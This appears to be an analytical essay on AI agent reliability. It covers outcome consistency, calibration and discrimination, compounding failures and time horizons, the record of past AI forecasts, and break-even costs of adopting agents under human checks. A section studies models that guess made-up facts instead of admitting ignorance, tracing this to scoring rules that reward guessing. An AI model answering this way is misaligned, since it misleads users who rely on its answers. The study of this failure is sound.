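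A fairer comparison uses two models whose accuracies are equally far from 50%, since the formula treats 20% and 80% alike. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give scores for such a pair, with Claude 3 Haiku among the oldest models in the study and GPT-5.5 among the newest. Their published scores are consistent with three runs per task rather than five, and we can use that to estimate how many tasks each model solved in every run.

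| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.829 |
| Tasks solved every time (inferred) | 1 to 3 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks solved sometimes (inferred) | 7 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved (inferred) | 16 to 18 | 2 or 3 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

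Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. But this measure doesn't capture most of the improvement that matters to someone handing over these tasks, such as a customer service manager. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from at most 12% to around 70%. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, Haiku also failed at least once on 70% or more, and GPT-5.5 on about a fifth.

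The rest of the reported lag doesn't depend much on this formula. Outcome consistency makes up about a ninth of the overall score, so even if the formula had lowered it by 0.3, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.03. On GAIA, the preprint's slopes imply that accuracy rose by 0.42 in two years and reliability by 0.06.

Between Haiku and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, accuracy rose by 0.59 and overall reliability by 0.19, about a third as much. But reliability started at 0.70, partly because Haiku already scored 0.98 on robustness, so it had less room to rise. Accuracy closed 74% of its gap to a perfect score, and reliability closed 63%. Measured this way, most of reliability's lag on τ-bench disappears, although the comparison involves only two models.

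The lag on GAIA is harder to dismiss. The most accurate agent had an overall reliability of 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 of an agent with 25.7% accuracy. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline: reliability has lagged on open-ended tasks, but much less clearly on structured ones. Even this conclusion rests on two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could change the result.

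### Failures that cluster in a few tasks

Two AI agents that each rebook 90% of trips correctly can need very different amounts of checking. If one fails only on trips with more than one airline, a travel desk can give those trips to a clerk. If the other fails at random, the desk has to check every trip it rebooks.

Failures often cluster on particular tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's failures on τ-bench were mostly on tasks it never solved, and Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra made nearly all of its errors on a few questions in their benchmark, Humanity's First Exam. If an agent repeats one kind of request every day, clustering makes a long run of successes much more likely on the requests it can do. It doesn't help with a job of ten different tasks, because any of the ten could be one that the agent always fails.

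Users benefit from clustering only if they know which tasks will fail. They can learn this from records of past work, or the agent can warn them. The study uses two measures of how well agents can give this warning. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent stated higher confidence in the success, so guessing would give 0.5.

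An agent can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. On GAIA, models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at picking out the questions they will get wrong. The most accurate agent had a discrimination of 0.57, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5's 0.72 on τ-bench is more useful, perhaps because the simulated customer's replies hint at whether the task is going well.

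These results come from asking agents after each task how confident they are. A program trained on records of past successes and failures might predict failures better, but it would need labeled data for each model. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the agents because most users of commercial models have no other method available. Low discrimination therefore means that agents' reported confidence is currently a poor way to tell their successes from their failures, but other methods might still predict those failures.

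### How failures compound

Failures add up in jobs with many steps. Kahn describes three medical AI tools used in sequence. The first read mammograms with 90% accuracy, the second turned recorded examinations into notes with 85%, and the third made diagnoses with 97%. Together they were right 74% of the time, which is the product of the three figures and the result expected if the tools' errors are independent. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, on the same difficult patients, the combined accuracy would be 85%. If they never failed on the same patient, it would be 72%.

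Fortune (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on a much longer chain, with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps. Hassabis described the chance of a correct answer at the end as "random." If any single error made the answer wrong, the chance would be far lower, at less than one in a billion trillion. Agents that finish very long tasks must therefore make far fewer errors or correct nearly all of them.

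*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this idea to METR's time horizons. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Forethought's web version of the essay gives one possible reason, which is that a task may consist of many steps and a failure at any one of them may end the attempt.

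Under this model, the horizon at any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% success horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. A 69-fold increase takes about six doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. If an agent completes half of its eight-hour tasks today, one that completes 99% of them would follow nearly two years later.

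GPT-5's results don't fit the formula well. Its 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 44 minutes. METR's figure is 25 minutes, which makes the ratio of the two horizons 0.18 instead of 0.32. Newer success rates from OpenAI's own research imply ratios also below 0.32, at about 0.25 in March 2026 and 0.12 in October, although the 80% figures there are extrapolations. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, according to Ord in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

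In that February 2026 post, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A re-analysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, which describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6. People had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than the models' does.

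This change requires raising the ratio in the formula to the power 1/k. The table compares the two versions and lists the time needed to catch up at METR's doubling time.

| Success rate | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 of the 50% horizon (6 months) | 0.15 (10 months) |
| 90% | 0.15 (10 months) | 0.04 (16 months) |
| 99% | 1/69 (22 months) | About 1/1,160 (37 months) |

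The new version puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25. It also makes high reliability look much further away. If the work week given for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, and two minutes if the risk falls.

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-risk model and, in Ord's example, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The curves nearly agree around 50% but diverge at the extremes, where there is little data, so neither estimate of the 99% horizon is safe to plan around. Ord leans slightly toward the falling-risk model but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

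The falling risk may also be another sign of clustering. The analysis compares success rates on tasks of different lengths and doesn't track when each agent fails. If agents always fail at a few short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, their risk will appear to start high and then fall, even if no agent becomes steadier as it works. In that case, removing a few specific weaknesses could greatly lengthen the 99% horizon.

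The value of k has hardly changed as models have improved, which is the most useful result for a forecaster. Progress has come from a lower risk of failure throughout the task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon rather than plateau, though it will lag far behind.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Some failures happen when a model makes up a fact it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort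 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates don't measure how often a user will get a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 177 wrongly and declines the other 123. Its rate is 59%, because it answered wrongly on 177 of the 300 questions it didn't get right. A model that answers 300 correctly and 413 wrongly, and declines the rest, has the same rate but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A model could reach 0% by declining every question.

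Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common scoring rules encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure, and developers who train or choose models by these scores will tend to get models that guess.

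They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such rules, because one extra test for invented facts would have little influence while most other tests still rewarded guessing.

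The large spread between leading models supports this argument. Gemini 4 Carbon was Artificial Analysis' top-ranked model when it had a rate of 11%, so a highly capable model does not have to guess often. Google probably trained its models to decline more often, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably put less weight on this, though none of these figures is direct evidence of how the companies trained their models. The effort settings also differ, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

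But how often a model guesses depends on more than how confident the developer requires it to be before it answers. It also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the developer can't simply choose. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and its confidence carried no information. To get down to four wrong answers, a hallucination rate of 4%, it would have to decline 90 questions. It would then give only six right answers, which would make it nearly useless. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the same model could keep all 60 right answers and give no wrong ones.

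The rates therefore show that developers can reduce guessing, but not how many correct answers are lost as a result. A buyer should compare both figures, and ideally run the model on questions from its own work. How readily a model should guess also depends on the use. A pharmacist checking a dose would rather have no answer than a guess that is right 30% of the time, but someone looking for ideas may prefer the guess.

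### Which parts are likely to improve

Reliability has been slow to improve partly because few developers compete on it. The parts that have improved are easy to target in training. Rabanser and colleagues think the gains in calibration and compliance suggest that developers worked on them deliberately, although they can't confirm this without seeing the companies' training methods. Training can target both because a program can compare stated confidence with results, and many company rules, such as a limit on refunds, are simple to check. Guessing is also easy to target, and the gap between Google's models and the others suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce guessing within a model generation or two if they chose to.

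Training should also reduce agents' sensitivity to wording. A developer can have a model rewrite each instruction in several ways and reward the agent only when it handles every version correctly. This method is cheap, since a model can write the rewordings, as GPT-4o did for the Princeton team. The evidence that it would work on open-ended tasks is weaker, since a small misunderstanding at the start of a web search can lead an agent to a quite different result.

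Outcome consistency should improve on tasks whose results a program can check, because reinforcement learning gets its signal from tasks that a model solves only some of the time. That signal fades as success rates rise. When a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, 57% of batches of eight attempts include at least one failure to learn from. At 99% success, 8% of batches do, and at 99.9%, only 0.8% do. Each further tenfold reduction in failures therefore requires about ten times as many attempts, unless developers find a way to pick out the hard cases.

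In their post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the linear trend would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they reject this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% sure that an agent had reached even 99.9%.

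Discrimination on open-ended tasks is the hardest part to forecast. Developers could train for it, since stated confidence is as easy to score on these tasks as on others, but two years of progress brought no clear gain on GAIA. Developers may not have tried, or agents may be unable to anticipate what they will find on the web. If GAIA discrimination scores rise after a developer announces that it is training for this, that would favor the first explanation. Until then, a forecast that agents will fail less often is better supported than a forecast that they will be able to warn users which results are wrong.

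## How past forecasts of progress and of plateaus turned out

Since early 2025, most published forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18.

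Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the table includes some of his answers.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
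| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

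The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Alpöge and Claude found a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, as he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

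Todd is more bullish about AI than most people, and he chose which forecasts to review. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so his conclusion also supports his earlier work. But he includes forecasts that don't help his case. His own median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. LEAP's members also seem to think they were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations in the nine months to spring 2026.

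### A survey that came closer

A different group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| | Median forecast | Result |
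|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

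On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. Three of the four forecasts were too low, though one by less than a point.

These forecasters had some advantages over the people Todd reviewed. They followed AI closely and had to predict only about a year ahead. Some also answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. But a general belief in fast progress doesn't seem to have helped, since respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

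The survey respondents' forecast of revenue was too low by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19 billion, which was still too low.

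### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in that survey, although her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

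Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little because growth seemed to have sped up. Her later calculations in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* show that the forecast depends heavily on which years set the trend. Using METR's doubling time since 2019 (212 days) gives 16 hours, using the one since 2024 (118 days) gives 43 hours, and using the one for 2025 alone (roughly 3.5 months) gives 54 hours.

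On 20 February, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected it to about 12 hours in March. In five weeks, the record had made half the progress that Cotra expected in a year. The estimate was very uncertain, so she also looked at the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four on all six runs. On 5 March, she revised her forecast to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

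In November, Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is 1.7 times Cotra's January median and at the top of her range. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would reach a little under 80 hours. The January median looks too low and the March revision somewhat too high.

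Neither is certain, because the measurement is so rough. If the human completion times are off by as much as ErnestScribbler allowed for, the true horizon in November could be from 17 to 92 hours, which includes her original median.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave about an 80% chance to each of five tasks and about a 20% chance to each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August:

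| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |
| Playing games | Finish Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not done |
| Making games | Make a decent two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
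| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: not done |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete one of the five harder tasks by the end of the year, and by August it arguably had, so the results are also consistent with good forecasts. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to favor AI.

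### Predictions of a plateau

On the Metaculus question about whether the next generation of models would plateau, forecasters put the chance at 3% for GPT-5 and not much higher for Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2 Ultra. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus came out before the deadline, but Google never released Gemini 2 Ultra.

Many people thought GPT-5 marked a plateau in AI progress, but their disappointment with the product was poor evidence about the trend. Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This*, written two weeks after the release in August 2025, describes GPT-5 as slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, an older model. However, GPT-5's time horizon was the longest METR had measured at that point, and a year later GPT-6 Astra's was about 17 times as long.

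The Metaculus forecasters were therefore right to think a lasting plateau unlikely. However, one outcome can't show that their 3% estimate was correct, because someone who gave a plateau a 20% chance would also look right today.

Some plateaus have occurred, such as the one in context windows that Kai Williams expected to last through 2026. That forecast covered one measure for one year, which is much easier to predict than the progress of AI as a whole.

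### Forecasts that expected too much

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also lower than predicted, though its revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

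Assessments of the AI 2027 scenario began to change in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

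It is too early to count this as a success for AI 2027. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and the share due to AI is a guess. The speed-up was also smaller in an index that covered every developer's models.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also began 2025 with high expectations. He thought AI could plausibly reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. One reader asked whether he was giving too much weight to a single release.

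At that rate, the record would have reached about 12 hours in September 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra's reported figure in September was more than three times that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

Greenblatt also explained one of his mistakes. He had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify as on METR's tasks, but came to think they were about 20 times as long. Easy verification helps developers train a model, and it also lets the model write its own tests as it works and fix its program until it passes them. Greenblatt had not given enough weight to the combination of these two effects. He thought judgment was improving much more slowly.

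Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI 2027 forecasters all expected too much from 2025 and then too little from 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved their dates for automated coding earlier by more than a year. A forecaster who simply corrects for last year's error can easily end up wrong in the other direction.

### Rates, ceilings and real use

Most of these errors were about rates of progress. AI progress sped up around 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look stuck shortly before its score climbs steeply.

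Errors about ceilings were less common, but some were very large. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a famous proof in effect assumed that the methods of 2024 would stop improving well before they could produce original mathematics. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve that implied a ceiling, and new models passed it within months. People who expected context windows to keep growing made the opposite mistake and set the ceiling too high.

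Forecasters greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Revenue doesn't directly measure useful work, however, because customers may pay for a system that still needs constant checking. Naam's comparison suggests that the tasks agents can complete are much shorter in companies than on benchmarks. Forecasters who predict that AI will be "useful" should therefore specify whether they mean sales, hours saved or tasks finished without help.

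### Is AI's set of skills fixed?

Forecasters often assume that AI will get better at what it already does and stay bad at the rest. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this approach has failed repeatedly. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do best at tasks where people could specify what counted as success, because a programmer had to write rules for every situation. Models that learn from examples then removed the need for such rules. In the 2010s those models mostly made predictions, such as whether a customer would repay a loan. Some economists came to see prediction as AI's purpose, but later models could also write and draw.

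Erdil's best example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Even a perfect projection of every entry would have missed most of what AI was doing by 2025.

Erdil accepts that trends work well for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends judging their intrinsic difficulty by how much training data exists, how hard feedback is to get and how well evolution has equipped people for them. In March 2025 he argued on this basis that AI should become good at science sooner than at perception and movement. AI has since made progress in mathematics but has had trouble reading clocks, which fits his argument well. The method is much weaker at predicting dates. Erdil's rough calculation gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by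 2030, and he thought the true figure was significantly higher but couldn't say what it was.

Frey and Osborne were also partly right. AI still improves fastest on tasks with measurable criteria for success, although those criteria now matter for training rather than programming. Their idea predicted fairly well which tasks AI would do first, but it was a poor guide to what AI would never do.

The main objection to Erdil's argument is that famous failures are a biased sample. Because a claim that AI will never do something can be proven wrong but not right, every settled claim of this kind will be a failure, even if most such claims are sensible.

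People can also list forecasts that were too optimistic, as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) does. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true. Bold predictions attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so this sample doesn't show that four in five AI forecasts are too optimistic.

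Of the forecasts here, LEAP's questions, the 2025 survey and Cotra's tasks avoid most of this bias because they were written down in advance, with a date and a probability. They support a weaker version of Erdil's claim. AI gained abilities that most forecasters had thought unlikely, especially in mathematics, but it had still not completed one of the forecast tasks, organizing a wedding.

### What base rate to use

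A forecaster can reasonably expect a benchmark score that is already rising to keep rising over the next year. Scores rose substantially on all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey. The median forecast missed by 10 points on average and by 20 at worst, so if a trend points to 60% in a year, a range of about 40% to 80% would be sensible.

The same few companies produced nearly all the progress, using similar methods, so five rising benchmarks are closer to one observation than to five. If those methods stopped working, most of the scores would probably stall together. The record is therefore too thin to distinguish a 3% chance of a general plateau next year from a 15% chance.

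The trend since 2024 has predicted time horizons better than the trend since 2019. That favors giving recent growth more weight, though the difference is based on about two years of data. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, the record provides no usable base rate. It shows that failure today is weak evidence about whether AI will be able to do a task within five years, and that a forecaster will learn more from asking why AI fails at it.

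## Deciding whether to adopt AI for a task it does badly

Whether to use AI for a task depends mainly on how bad each failure would be, so AI can be worth using for a task it often gets wrong and too risky for one it nearly always gets right. Forecasts matter when AI isn't worth using today, because the user then has to decide whether to wait and for how long.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose it costs a company $20 to have a clerk rebook a trip and $2 to have an AI agent do it. Each booking the agent gets wrong costs the company $600 on average, including a new ticket and the traveler's time. Assume for now that clerks never make mistakes.

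If the agent fails on a share f of requests, the average request costs $2 + $600 × f. This equals the clerk's $20 when f is 3%. The break-even failure rate, below which using AI costs less than not using it, is therefore

break-even failure rate = (human cost − AI cost) / loss per failure

An agent that fails 12% of the time costs $74 per request, nearly four times as much as the clerk. This comparison assumes the clerk makes no errors, which makes the AI look worse than it is. If clerks got 1% of bookings wrong and lost the same amount per error, the agent's break-even failure rate would rise to 4%.

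The failure rate has to halve twice to get from 12% to 3%. That takes two years if failures halve every year and four if they halve every two years. In general, the wait is the halving time multiplied by log₂(current failure rate / break-even rate). The desk can estimate the halving time by running its own requests through the last few models, but the formula assumes that failures keep halving at a steady rate, and if they level off at 4%, the agent will never break even.

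A cheaper agent would hardly shorten the wait. If its price fell from $2 to 20 cents, the break-even rate would rise only from 3% to 3.3%. Reducing the average loss per failure would help much more. If the desk switched to fares it could cancel within a day, and this cut the average loss to $300, the break-even rate would double to 6% and the desk would have to wait for only one halving.

The loss per failure is also the hardest figure to estimate, because a few disasters can account for most of it. If one failure in 100 costs $50,000 and the rest cost $100, the average is $599. A desk with records of 50 failures has a 60% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones. If it has seen none, it would estimate the loss at $100 and the break-even rate at 18%, and adopt an agent that actually costs it $74 per request.

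AI fails at many tasks far more than 3% of the time. VentureBeat (2026), summarizing Stanford HAI's report, gives accuracies of 60% to 90% for specialized fields such as tax, mortgage processing and legal reasoning. At the travel desk's prices, an agent that failed 10% of the time would be worth using without supervision only if a failure cost less than $180. At a 40% failure rate, that limit would drop to $45.

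### Assisting people instead of replacing them

The desk can also have a clerk check the agent's bookings. Suppose each check costs $6, and the clerk catches nine errors in ten and redoes those bookings for $20 each.

| | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| AI agent | $2.00 |
| Check | $6.00 |
| Redoing the 10.8% of bookings that the clerk finds faulty | $2.16 |
| Losses on the 1.2% that the clerk misses | $7.20 |
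| Total | $17.36 |

Supervised use costs about $17.40 per request and would already save the company about $26,000 a year on 10,000 requests, even though the agent's failure rate is four times the break-even rate.

The saving depends heavily on how accurately the clerk checks the bookings. The clerk has to catch at least 86% of the errors for supervised use to cost less than $20. If the clerk catches only 80%, supervised use costs $24.32. The saving would also disappear if the clerk sent back 15% of the correct bookings by mistake.

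Supervised use also delays the point at which the desk should let the agent work alone. At a 3% failure rate, the agent costs the same as a clerk if unsupervised, but only $10.34 if supervised. The check is worth its $6 until the failure rate falls to just over 1%. Starting from 12%, reaching that rate takes about 3.4 years if failures halve every year and 6.8 years if they halve every two years.

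Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* draws a similar distinction. It argues that moderate reliability may be good enough for AI that assists people, such as a coding assistant, because people review its output. For AI that replaces people's work, as in customer service, it considers a 90% success rate unacceptable if the failures are unpredictable. This is a sensible default, but the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. A 10% failure rate may be fine for sorting newsletters, while 0.1% may be too high for transferring money.

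### Knowing where the AI fails

Checking every result is unnecessary if failures cluster on a known kind of request, such as trips with more than one airline. Suppose these are 20% of all trips, and the agent fails on 56% of them and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is still 12%. If the desk gives those trips to clerks and lets the agent handle the others alone, the average request costs $10.40, much less than it would if every result were checked.

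*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) develops this idea mathematically. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers in between. Its expected error is largest in the middle of a long gap, and users don't know where the gaps are.

Users also encounter long gaps more often than short ones, even when the two are equally common. Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge, half of them two meters long and half eight. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would make the AI look more reliable than users find it.

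In this model, a user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if its average error is below what they can tolerate, as with the break-even failure rate. A user who can see the gaps benefits at any average error, by using the AI only where it is reliable. Gans's formulas imply that when the user who can't see the gaps just breaks even, the one who can gains about a third of what perfect answers on every task would be worth.

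The model shows why knowing an AI's weaknesses is valuable, but not how large the effect is in practice, because nobody has measured such gaps. Real benchmarks may instead make AI look less reliable than users find it, because many consist of questions much harder than those most users ask.

### How well people spot AI's mistakes

The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), found that professionals often trusted AI when they shouldn't have. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic tasks without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

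About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 was good at, such as suggesting ideas for a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The other half advised a company on its brands, which required combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) gives the share of consultants who made the right recommendation:

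| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts | 60% |

The introduction may have made people overconfident, but with 373 people split among three groups, the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

Two other results suggest why mistakes got through. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes on the case, while the two groups with AI finished about 7 and 11 minutes sooner. Among consultants who gave the wrong recommendation, graders also rated the work of those with AI as more coherent, by about 1.4 to 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. A manager would have had more trouble noticing that those recommendations were wrong.

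If GPT-4 pointed every consultant toward the wrong answer, 60% to 71% of them still reached the right one, well below the 86% that the travel desk needs. At those rates, supervised AI would cost $31 to $38 per request. The comparison is rough, because the consultants were solving a hard case, and checking a booking against a written policy should be easier.

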